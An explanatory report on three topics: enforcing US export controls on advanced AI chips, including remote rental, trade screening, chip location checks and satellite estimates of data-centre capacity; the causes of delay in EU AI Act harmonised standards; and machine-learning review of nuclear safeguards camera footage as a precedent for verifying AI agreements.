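Companies need a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced AI chips to China. Since November 2023 they have also needed one to supply the chips to a company elsewhere if its headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, a rule that BIS repeated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Both rules also cover Macau and the other countries under US arms embargoes.

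Chinese companies could still rent the chips. BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet wasn't an export, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore serve a customer that US companies weren't allowed to supply.

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s.

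The rule also adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will pass chips on (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

| Planned sale of advanced chips | Does the exporter need a licence? |
| --- | --- |
| To a company in China | Yes |
| To the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes |
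| To a Malaysian data-centre company | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
| To a US company's data centre in Malaysia | Usually not, but the exporter has to report the sale |
| To a European data centre that rents the equivalent of 1,000 H100s to Chinese companies | Yes, if the exporter knows about the rental |

BIS does license some chip sales to China, under conditions set out in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register in January. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of those to customers in the United States, and the buyer has to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. If sales are reported honestly, checking the 50% limit takes only simple arithmetic, but checking the screening would require finding out how a company in China treats its customers.

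### What BIS checks

BIS sometimes checks before a sale that the buyer is genuine. After delivery, an officer may visit the buyer to see whether the goods are there and in use as declared. The officer then recommends a rating of favourable, unfavourable or unverified. The rating is unverified if, for example, the company refuses entry or isn't at its address.

These visits are rare. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 checks after delivery in China and Hong Kong in the 2024 fiscal year, when US companies sent almost 1.8 million exports of all kinds there. That is about one check per 10,000 exports.

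The auditors also found that 99 of the 642 checks BIS had approved over five years were still open. Nobody had carried out 23 of them, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. Because of the delays, staff had failed to put Chinese companies on a watch list after 13 checks with bad results. Managers learned about these problems from the auditors. BIS's case software can't send reminders, so supervisors had to open each case to see whether it was overdue. An ordinary calendar program without AI would have helped.

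BIS is also short of people. Its head, Kessler, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. He asked to increase enforcement positions from 299 to 669 and officials overseas from 25 to 65. *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) reported that each enforcement officer had an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads.

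### What software could do

| Task | Data that go in | What comes out | Who would use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Link shell companies | Company registers, owners, directors, addresses | Groups of companies that probably have the same owner | Exporters and licensing staff |
| Flag odd trade records | Export declarations, routes, prices, payments | A ranked list of suspicious shipments | Enforcement analysts |
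| Screen licence applications | The application, product details, watch lists, past decisions | Missing facts and a draft risk rating | Licensing staff |
| Check a chip's location | The chip's reply to a signal and the time it took | The greatest possible distance from a trusted server | Chipmakers, exporters and inspectors |
| Find data centres | Satellite images, permits, company reports | An estimate of power and computing capacity | Researchers and intelligence agencies |

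Tracing links between companies matters more now that licence requirements depend on who ultimately owns the buyer. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News investigation which found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. AI can read registers in many languages and notice that two companies share a director or a rented office, but it can't find an owner who appears in no register. Whether a link matters also depends on the law. In November 2025 BIS suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist, the Entity List, to companies partly owned by those on it, so proof of such ownership had much less legal effect during the suspension.

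Software would probably help most quickly with screening trade records. The inspector general's other audit, on exports that might reach Russia and Belarus, found that BIS specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand and in spreadsheets (*Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026)). One specialist looked at shipments up to 12 months old and another went back five years. Most didn't mention using the bureau's own criteria for choosing high-risk shipments, and one had never heard of them. AI could apply the same criteria to every record each night.

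It would be hard to tell how well the AI was doing, though. The specialists kept no record of why they had chosen a shipment, so there are few past decisions to learn from. Court and penalty cases don't provide many answers either. Of the 290 cases related to Russia or Belarus that BIS had opened in the period the auditors studied, only seven had closed.

AI could check the paperwork for licence applications and draft recommendations, but those tasks may not be causing the delays. BIS took an average of 62 days per application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Warren, a critic of the bureau's leadership, cites reports that Kessler was holding up applications to review large numbers of documents himself. Kessler told Congress that BIS had been "rubber-stamping" licences under the previous administration.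 If applications are waiting for a decision from the bureau's leadership, faster drafting by junior staff would only lengthen the queue.

### Finding a chip by timing its reply

A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a request and gets the reply two milliseconds later, the chip can be at most 200 kilometres away. It could be in southern Malaysia, but not in China. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key stored on it, because otherwise any computer near the server could reply in its place.

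The check is much less informative when the reply is slow. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, a range that includes Hong Kong, or it could be nearby on a slow connection. An operator can add delay but can't remove it, so timing can prove that a chip is close to the server but not that it is far away. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline, which would make it look the same as one awaiting repair.

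AI could help engineers design a system for checking chips' locations and find ways to attack it. But governments or chipmakers would have to get the keys and software into chips before selling them, and someone would have to visit chips that stopped responding. Location checks also don't detect rental, so a chip in Malaysia would pass every check even if a Chinese company rented it all day.

### Why most alerts would be false

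Suppose 1 in 1,000 shipments is illicit, and a detector catches 95% of illicit shipments but also flags 5% of honest ones. Here is what happens to 100,000 shipments:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illicit | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alerts, or about 2%, are real. If each alert takes half a day to confirm or dismiss, one person would need nearly 12 years to check them all. If BIS divided the alerts equally among its 299 enforcement positions, each officer would get 17, almost as many as the 19 leads an officer already has, and most officers would find no smugglers among them.

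Catching more smugglers hardly changes this. If a detector flagged every illicit shipment but also 5% of honest ones, still only 2% of its alerts would be correct. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the detector flagged only 0.1% of honest shipments, about half of its alerts would be correct.

One way to get closer to that is to investigate each alert with different data before a person sees it. Suppose an AI agent reads the company registers and payment records for all 5,090 flagged shipments, and is as accurate as the first detector. If its mistakes are independent of the detector's, 340 alerts remain and 90 of them are real, about one in four, but 10 smugglers escape instead of five. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because an honest new trading company with a rented office and one large customer, for example, looks suspicious in both sets of records.

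This could still save investigators a lot of time, since people currently do the reading. Past checks also provide a baseline for judging the tools. Of the 676 checks on exports related to Russia and Belarus, all on shipments that specialists had picked as risky, 38 (just under 6%) ended in an unfavourable rating, and officers couldn't complete another 94. If an AI picked the next 676 and officers found violations in 15% of them, it would clearly be better at choosing than the specialists were. BIS would also have to send officers to some shipments chosen at random to find out what both had missed.

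### From lead to criminal charge

A site visit doesn't always reveal whether chips have been diverted. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people in a scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to China. Choudhury's *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (2026) reports that the group worked at the server manufacturer Super Micro Computer, that the servers were worth at least $2.5 billion, and that the group allegedly used fake equipment to mislead an American inspector. In December prosecutors added a Chinese electronics executive to the case. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says the defendants acted partly for Megaspeed and its customers. Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) also names the company. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

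If the allegations are true, the physical check was worse than useless, because it produced false evidence that the servers were where they should be. A better inspection wouldn't need many more hours. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers. If half of a group that size were dummies, an inspector who switched on ten machines chosen at random would have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one dummy. If only 5% were dummies, she would need to test about 58 machines for a 95% chance. Software could choose the sample and compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's records, but the inspector has to be free to pick any machine in the building.

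Records and a search mattered more in an earlier case. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a small exporter in California. The company had sent goods to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but prosecutors said the payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China. Software with access to both shipping and bank records could have flagged that mismatch. Agents searched the company's office and found phone messages about sending chips to China through Malaysia. Such messages are powerful evidence because prosecutors must show that a defendant knowingly broke the law, and an odd payment may have an innocent explanation.

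Analysis can point to a company, but investigators still need a judge's permission to search it and often need another country's help. BIS cases generally take four to five years from opening to closure. AI could shorten the parts that involve reading seized messages and invoices. Even so, the chips will probably be several generations old by the end of a case, so the main benefit of a conviction is to deter others.

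Deterrence may be improving. Kessler said that BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Criminal cases have also continued, including one described in the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). But the penalties don't show what share of smugglers the government catches.

### Estimating a data centre's capacity from space

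Large data centres are harder to hide than chips, because they need a lot of cooling. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the capacity of a campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI, using satellite images and public documents. Their method had five steps:

1. They ruled out buildings with little cooling equipment on the roof, since AI servers use far more power in the same space than ordinary ones. Four buildings were left.
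2. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated how much heat the buildings could get rid of and so how much power the computers could use. The answer was 286 megawatts.
3. They looked for signs of activity, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred colours that showed a fan was turning. Three of the four buildings seemed to be running.
4. They assumed that each building contained the mix of chips that Huawei had been selling four months before it opened. This gave about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
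5. They converted these into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, counting a 910C as about three quarters of an H100.

Horinger's estimated capacity was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Although this range is wide, it shows that Horinger is far smaller than SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, whose capacity is about 14 times the central estimate.

AI could do much of this work. It could count cooling units in new images every week and read Chinese permits and company reports. Researchers could give it good feedback on its power estimates by testing it on data centres whose power use is public.

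The fourth step is harder to check because satellite images don't show which chips are in the racks. If an operator filled the same buildings with smuggled Nvidia chips, the roofs would look much the same, but the true computing capacity would be higher than the estimate, since Nvidia's chips do more work with the same power. Images can therefore reveal a large data centre without showing whether anyone has broken the export rules.

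Finding a site that nobody has announced is also harder than measuring Horinger, which Huawei describes in its own documents. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry, has mapped more than 1,000 data centres in China with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts. Horinger's AI buildings would be about 1% of that. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), the firm's introduction to this data, notes that published estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of 15. With estimates that far apart, an undeclared site with 1% of the capacity wouldn't show up in the totals, so analysts would have to find such sites one at a time.

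This may be good enough for an agreement that limits only the very largest data centres, but it doesn't help enforce the November rule on rentals. The equivalent of 760 H100s needs only about a megawatt and would fit into part of an ordinary data centre. The uncertainty about Horinger alone is around 140 times that much computing. To find out who is renting a few hundred chips in Malaysia, BIS needs the operator's customer records or an employee who is willing to talk.

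## Whether drafting or agreement holds up AI technical standards

Drafting is only part of the time it takes to make a technical standard. People also have to comment on the text, settle their differences and vote, and in the European Union the Commission then checks whether the standard fits the law. AI can write a plausible draft in minutes, so how much it can speed up the process depends on how much of the delay comes from drafting. In the main European case, problems with the text caused some of the delay, but a shortage of experts, disagreement and official procedure seem to have caused more.

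### How a standard is made

Two global bodies, ISO and IEC, run a joint committee on AI called SC 42, and their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, run one called JTC 21. The members of both committees are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, which send experts to the working groups that write the standards. Most of these experts have other jobs, and their employers pay for the time they spend on standards.

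| Stage | What happens | Usual length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start, and enough of them have to offer experts | About three months |
| Working draft | A working group writes the text | Varies most |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment and the working group answers, sometimes more than once | Two to four months a round |
| Enquiry | National bodies consult at home, then vote and send comments | Three months |
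| Final vote | National bodies accept or reject the finished text | Two months |
| Publication | The standards body edits and issues the document | Weeks or months |

The committees work by consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important part of the interests concerned. They must also try to consider everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, so an expert who keeps objecting has a right to be heard but no veto. The chair must judge whether the opposition is broad enough to prevent consensus.

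Drafts must also pass formal votes. At the ISO enquiry stage, at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against. If 28 members vote, 20 for and eight against, the draft passes the first test with 71% in favour but fails the second with 29% against. CEN and CENELEC give larger countries' votes more weight.

ISO committees can choose a schedule of 18, 24 or 36 months. European standards often take longer. CEN-CENELEC's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request*, a set of slides from 2024, gives three to five years as normal and includes the question of how the committee could finish in two. The Commission puts the European average at six years and wants to reduce it to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*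 (2026).

Suppose a standard takes 36 months, including eight months of drafting. If AI made drafting ten times as fast, it would take 0.8 months and the total would fall to 28.8. By Amdahl's law, the whole process would be 25% faster. Instant drafting would make it only 29% faster. The Commission's plan to go from six years to four would make the process 50% faster, and it relies on rule changes such as clearer deadlines and more use of specifications written elsewhere.

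### The European standards for the AI Act

The AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring or law enforcement, but leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. These are European standards that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. Companies don't have to use them, but if a company follows a standard, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

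The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 2023 | The Commission asks for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission revises its request and extends the deadline to August |
| August 2025 | They miss the new deadline |
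| October 2025 | They adopt exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | They adopt the first standard, and the EU postpones the duties for high-risk AI |
| October 2026 | The first standard gains legal effect; the rest are still in development |

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC changed who wrote the drafts and how they would approve them. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see each draft for information and final comments. If a draft passed its enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the final vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version. Two weeks earlier, CEN and CENELEC had stopped registering new projects unrelated to the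 Commission's request so that experts could concentrate on the delayed drafts.

Some experts in the working groups objected, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. The newsletter doesn't list their concerns, but an obvious weakness of the plan is that a serious fault found during the enquiry may still be in the standard when it gains legal effect. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and JTC 21's chair wrote an implementation plan to address the concerns.

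People outside the committee had complained even earlier. In the winter of 2024–25, people who wrote a report on AI standards questioned the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts in JTC 21. Their complaint went to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions and opened an inquiry in the summer of 2025. In November 2026, she asked the Commission to develop these standards more transparently (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

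The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists late standards and late preparations by national authorities among its reasons for postponing the duties. Most of them were due to apply in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The final law sets these fixed dates instead of the conditional start the Commission had proposed.

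### What caused each delay

The draft standards ran into different problems, which AI could help with to different degrees.

| Document | What happened | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality management | The existing ISO/IEC standard didn't cover everything in the Act, so JTC 21 wrote its own | Text |
| Cybersecurity | The Commission found that the draft needed improvements to qualify as a harmonised standard, so the team rewrote it | Text |
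| Datasets | The working group had no full draft by late 2025 and asked for more contributions | Expert time |
| Risk management | The working group had to review more than 400 requests to reconsider points | Disagreement |
| Transparency taxonomy (ISO/IEC) | The document was ready for publication but got stuck in administration | Procedure |

The cybersecurity draft is the strongest example of where AI could have helped. An AI could have compared each clause with the Act before the Commission did, and suggested wording for whatever was missing. AI could draft and update the required annex that links a candidate harmonised standard's clauses to the law. It could also look for contradictions between drafts, a problem serious enough that JTC 21 set up a forum on it.

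The Commission blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's report from a JTC 21 meeting in November 2025. AI might relieve such a shortage, since models have much of the relevant technical knowledge. But the Commission had a reason to prefer this explanation, because it had set the deadline itself. Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, gives three other reasons: the timetable was tight, the committee was one of the largest and most diverse in memory, and the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established practice.

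Smith's last reason is that before a committee can specify how to measure bias in a hiring system, researchers have to find a measure that works. AI may speed up that research, but the date of the standard then depends on progress in evaluation science, with the feedback problems that affect it. If the committee standardises a poor measure to meet a deadline, thousands of companies may use it.

The committee's size also matters because discussing requests takes time. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the November meeting. If a working group spent 15 minutes on each of 400 requests, it would need 50 two-hour meetings, or about a year if it met weekly. If AI could group the duplicates and propose acceptable answers to all the minor points, leaving 100 requests to discuss, the group would need 13 meetings. It is harder to predict whether the group would accept those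 answers without discussion, because a request to reconsider usually comes from someone who disliked the previous answer.

The 2024 CEN-CENELEC slides also list the people JTC 21 needed, with one exclamation mark after "People who can write" and two after "People who can build consensus". The punctuation is weak evidence that consensus-building was the greater need, but it fits what happened the following year.

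Some of the time was spent on avoidable waiting. ISO registered a draft on the logging of AI systems on 17 September 2025, but the three-month vote didn't open until 18 November, because ISO allows time for translation first. AI could translate the text in minutes and a person could check it in a few days, which would save most of those two months even if agreement took just as long.

### From agreement to legal effect

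A standard can take a year to gain legal effect after its writers agree on a draft. EN 18286, the quality management standard, tells AI providers how to organise their internal controls, documentation and maintenance. Its working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025. The standard gained legal effect exactly a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

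| Period | Days | Usual work in this period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the working group's agreement to the end of the enquiry | 100 | Preparing the text, then national consultation and voting |
| From the end of the enquiry to adoption | 171 | Answering comments, editing and any final vote |
| From adoption to the Official Journal | 94 | Publication and the Commission's review |

Quicker drafting before October 2025 would have started this year-long process earlier but not shortened it. AI could still help during the process by sorting comments and comparing the text with the law. If AI had cut each of the last two periods to a month, the whole process would have taken about 160 days. But national bodies would also have had to decide much faster, and the enquiry lasts three months partly to give small companies and charities time to notice the draft, read it and form an opinion.

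The European Commission also has to take responsibility for the result. Its *General FAQ* describes a substantive review after publication to check that a standard accurately reflects the Act. In late 2025, officials said they would also assess each draft before its enquiry. Finding problems early should prevent some late rewrites, and AI could do much of the work of comparing drafts with the Act. A standard's legal effect would still come from the Commission's decision to list it.

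If a working group agrees on the text of one of the remaining standards in December 2026 and the later stages again take a year, the standard will gain legal effect just as the first postponed duties begin, leaving companies no time to put it into practice. Drafts that have already passed their enquiry by then could be ready sooner.

The first standard, EN 18286, is a useful start for companies, though CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) goes further and says it "changes everything". The standard covers only one part of the Act, and companies still lack harmonised standards for areas such as risk management and cybersecurity.

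### How standards bodies use AI

There is little public evidence about how much AI speeds up standards work. No published trial seems to have compared committees with and without AI on similar drafting jobs, or measured how many AI-written answers to comments a working group accepted. Editors probably use AI informally, as most people who write for a living now do. But JTC 21's projects are confidential, so an editor can't paste a draft into a public chatbot. To use AI on live drafts, a committee would need a private system and rules on whether members had to disclose AI-written text.

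The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is testing a different way to speed up the early stages. In a pilot that began in 2025, NIST collects ideas from anyone who wants to contribute, writes a preliminary text called a zero draft, and offers it to a standards body as the starting point for a normal project. The first topics included testing AI systems and documenting models and datasets. Although people write the zero drafts, the pilot is relevant to AI drafting because it tests whether a committee finishes sooner when it starts with a good text.

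Faster drafting may not speed up agreement, because committee members who had no part in writing a draft may want to reopen choices that its drafters considered settled. JTC 21 had to decide whether to work from international texts, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that by September 2024 it had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC. One difficulty is that ISO's general guidance on risk management defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act concerns harm to people's health, safety and rights. A polished draft based on the wrong definition of risk might save very little time.

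Researchers could compare how long NIST's zero drafts and ordinary proposals take to reach the enquiry stage, and how many technical comments each receives. They could then repeat the comparison with drafts that AI wrote from the same public contributions. There would be few projects to compare, and topics differ in difficulty, so only a large effect would be convincing.

### Whether AI could shorten the disagreement

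The calculation above may underestimate how much time AI could save, because it assumes AI can't shorten the 28 months spent reaching agreement. Committee members often disagree because a sentence is ambiguous or they expect different consequences from it. If two experts argue about whether a proposed accuracy test is too strict for small companies, an AI agent could run the test on 50 existing systems overnight and show them how many would fail. It could also write three alternative clauses and explain which objections each one addresses.

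If handling comments takes 12 of the 28 months and AI halves that time, the whole process, with faster drafting included, would take 22.8 months instead of 36. That would make it 58% faster, compared with 25% from faster drafting alone. Halving the time spent on comments would save 6 months, almost as much as the 7.2 months saved by making drafting ten times as fast.

Some experimental evidence suggests that AI can help people agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which small groups of people in Britain discussed divisive political questions in writing. An AI wrote statements meant to express each group's common view and revised them after criticism. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. But the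 participants weren't representing anyone, and they had nothing to lose by accepting a compromise. An expert whose employer would have to redesign a product may fully understand the other side and still object.

AI could also prolong disagreement by making objections easier to write. ISO ignores a vote against a draft unless the voter gives technical reasons, which used to take some effort. Now anyone can ask an AI for 50 plausible technical objections, and the committee has to consider them. If AI doubles the number of comments and halves the time spent on each, the committee spends as long on them as before.

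AI will probably reduce the total time spent on comments, at least where most members want a standard soon. It can filter out repetition, and a committee can set a strict time limit for each phase of answering comments, as JTC 21 planned to do in late 2025. The remaining disputes will be those in which people want different things. AI can work out what each option would cost, but someone with the authority to speak for a country or an industry has to accept one.

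### Standards set by a few parties

A standard takes much less time when fewer people have to agree to it. In the United States, minimum standards for AI companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). That is four months after companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Six companies have agreed to take the first steps, forming internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors, by the end of December.

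The American document covers a similar subject to EN 18286, which took 41 months from the Commission's request to its legal effect. The two aren't equivalent, because EN 18286 applies to providers of many kinds of AI and gives them a legal advantage. The American deadline could also slip. But EN 18286 took about ten times as long as the American document is planned to take, and that difference is far too large to explain by the speed of writing.

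The EU has used a faster process too. Independent experts wrote its code of practice for general-purpose models in under a year, from September 2024 to July 2025, though they finished two months late. They had to consider comments from around a thousand participants but didn't need their consensus. The code is only a partial substitute for a harmonised standard, because the authorities don't presume that a company following it complies with the law. As of October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested standards for these models, so neither drafting nor disagreement explains why there are none.

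AI drafting would speed up such small groups more than large committees, because writing takes up a larger share of their time. If half of a four-month project is drafting and AI does that half ten times as fast, the project takes 2.2 months and is 82% faster, compared with 25% for the 36-month standard. Governments that want rules to keep pace with AI may therefore rely more on small groups. The Commission can already write "common specifications" itself when harmonised standards aren't ready, and its October 2026 proposal would clarify when it can do so.

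This would change the human work as well as speed it up. A small group needs fewer editors and negotiators, but it is also more likely to overlook a problem that only a hospital, a trade union or a small company would notice. AI could predict each one's objections to a draft. These organizations would still have good reason to want a seat on the committee, because a committee can dismiss a predicted objection more easily than one that a member keeps raising.

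## Nuclear surveillance review as a precedent for verifying AI agreements

Nuclear inspectors already use AI to help check whether countries are keeping an international agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, in the EU, also the Euratom inspectorate use cameras in nuclear plants to record what happens between visits. Inspectors review the images to check that nuclear material moved only as declared. An operator might declare that it moved two casks (heavy containers) of spent fuel from the cooling pool to dry storage in March. If the images show a third cask, the inspectors have to find out what was in it, because spent fuel contains plutonium.

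The review is slow because very little of the footage matters. In Luxembourg, Euratom's inspectors go through thousands of hours of video from the EU's around 100 nuclear power plants and many other installations. A month of video from some plants takes several person-days to review, according to Thomas, Passerini and colleagues (2021) in *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*.

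### From motion detection to trained models

The traditional aid in surveillance review is motion detection, which flags any image that differs enough from the one before. It can't tell a cask from a worker walking past. In January 2020, the IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop* discussed how machine learning might do better.

By 2021 the agency had developed a proof of concept with Brookhaven and Sandia, two American national laboratories. The team marked casks by hand in 2,384 images from 23 cameras at five nuclear facilities. They used about 1,900 images to train YOLOv3, an existing object-detection model, and tested it on the other 475, where it reached a mean average precision of 92.9%.

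Precision is the share of flagged objects that really are casks, and recall is the share of real casks that the model flags. A more sensitive setting raises recall but usually lowers precision. The 92.9% figure is mean average precision, which summarises this trade-off across all settings, so it isn't the share of casks that the model found. The team chose the test images at random from the same collection, so the result is little evidence of how well the model would work with a new camera in a sixth plant.

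A model that misses a cask in one image may also detect it in another image from the same journey. If a cask appears in five images and the model has an 80% chance of detecting it in each, the chance of missing it in all five is only 0.03% if the errors are independent. They may not be, since a pillar could hide the cask in every image.

The next step was to recognise movements. *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) reports some early success with a model that detected from short clips when a cask entered or left a pool. The team also planned to process images as they arrived at headquarters, so that inspectors wouldn't have to wait for the software. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this for CANDU plants,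 which use a Canadian reactor design and produce footage that is especially burdensome to review. The system flags cask movements in the inspectors' usual software and can fill in part of the report. In tests it was far more accurate than motion detection.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) worked on a different problem, the shortage of training images. Plants differ so much that a model trained for one may be useless in another. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues explain in *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance* that inspectors don't have time to label thousands of images for each plant, and that the images are too sensitive to send to outside labellers.

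They responded by letting inspectors train the models themselves. The current version, the Next Generation Model Trainer, starts with a general vision model and adds a small classifier for each camera and area of interest. The inspector labels some images, and the software applies those labels to similar images and selects the most useful images to label next. This is pipeline automation, because people still decide what each classifier should look for.

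### What the fall from 700 to 11 measures

The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (19 May 2026) reports that inspectors who use the tool may need to examine only 11 events instead of 700 from six months of footage, a cut of 98%. If an inspector spends two minutes on each event, the review would take 22 minutes instead of more than 23 hours.

But the reduction alone says nothing about missed events. Suppose that 10 of the 700 events are real cask movements. Three very different tools could all show the inspector 11 events:

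| Tool | Real movements shown | Real movements missed | False alarms | Cut in events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent | 10 | 0 | 1 | 98% |
| Poor | 6 | 4 | 5 | 98% |
| Picks events at random | Usually 0 | Usually 10 | Usually 11 | 98% |

The JRC says its tool still spots "everything that matters", but doesn't give the recall or the number of real movements behind that statement. The abstract of the technical paper on the tool, *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026), mentions a validation campaign at the nuclear inspectorates but gives no recall or miss rate either.

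A perfect record in a small test would also prove little. If the tool found all 10 real movements, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Testers could get a larger sample by pooling results from many plants, but every camera has its own classifier, so success at one plant is weaker evidence about the next.

A deeper problem with any such test is that almost all the available footage shows honest work. A classifier may recognise every ordinary cask and still overlook fuel in an unfamiliar container. By 2021 the IAEA team had begun to explore a model that flags any unexpected behaviour. This might help, but somebody would have to stage convincing diversions to test it.

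The tool should be compared with human inspectors, who also miss things, especially after 600 false alarms. If inspectors catch, for example, 90% of staged diversions unaided and 97% with the tool, then the tool makes inspections both cheaper and better. The published figures don't show whether inspectors catch more diversions with the tool.

### Why people still draw the conclusions

The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, which summarises a January 2025 workshop with 30 outside experts, says that AI is already useful for reviewing footage but "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". Under a disclaimer, the participants are responsible for the views expressed, so this isn't quite a binding policy.

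A safeguards conclusion is a judgement about a country, for example that all its declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) lists three sources for it: what the state reports, what the IAEA learns from its own activities, and other relevant information, such as scientific papers and satellite images. Camera footage is part of the second source. An analyst may have to weigh a suspicious satellite image against footage that shows nothing wrong, and consider whether somebody used AI to forge the image.

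The workshop summary gives several reasons for caution, and better AI would remove only some of them.

| Reason | Would a much better model remove it? |
| --- | --- |
| Models invent plausible answers | Mostly, and tests could show how often it still happens |
| Training data may be biased or unrepresentative | Partly, but examples of real cheating would still be scarce |
| A model's decisions are hard to explain | Partly |
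| The agency has strict security rules and limited computing | No, though money for secure computers would help |
| People should control the findings | No, because this is about who is responsible |

The technical reasons quickly became outdated. The summary says that AI "does not reason but generates patterns from data", which is hard to reconcile with models that now choose experiments more efficiently than expert researchers. NEI Magazine's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium* reports that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, nonetheless repeated the general point at a later meeting, saying that "AI still needs a human to make sure it is right".

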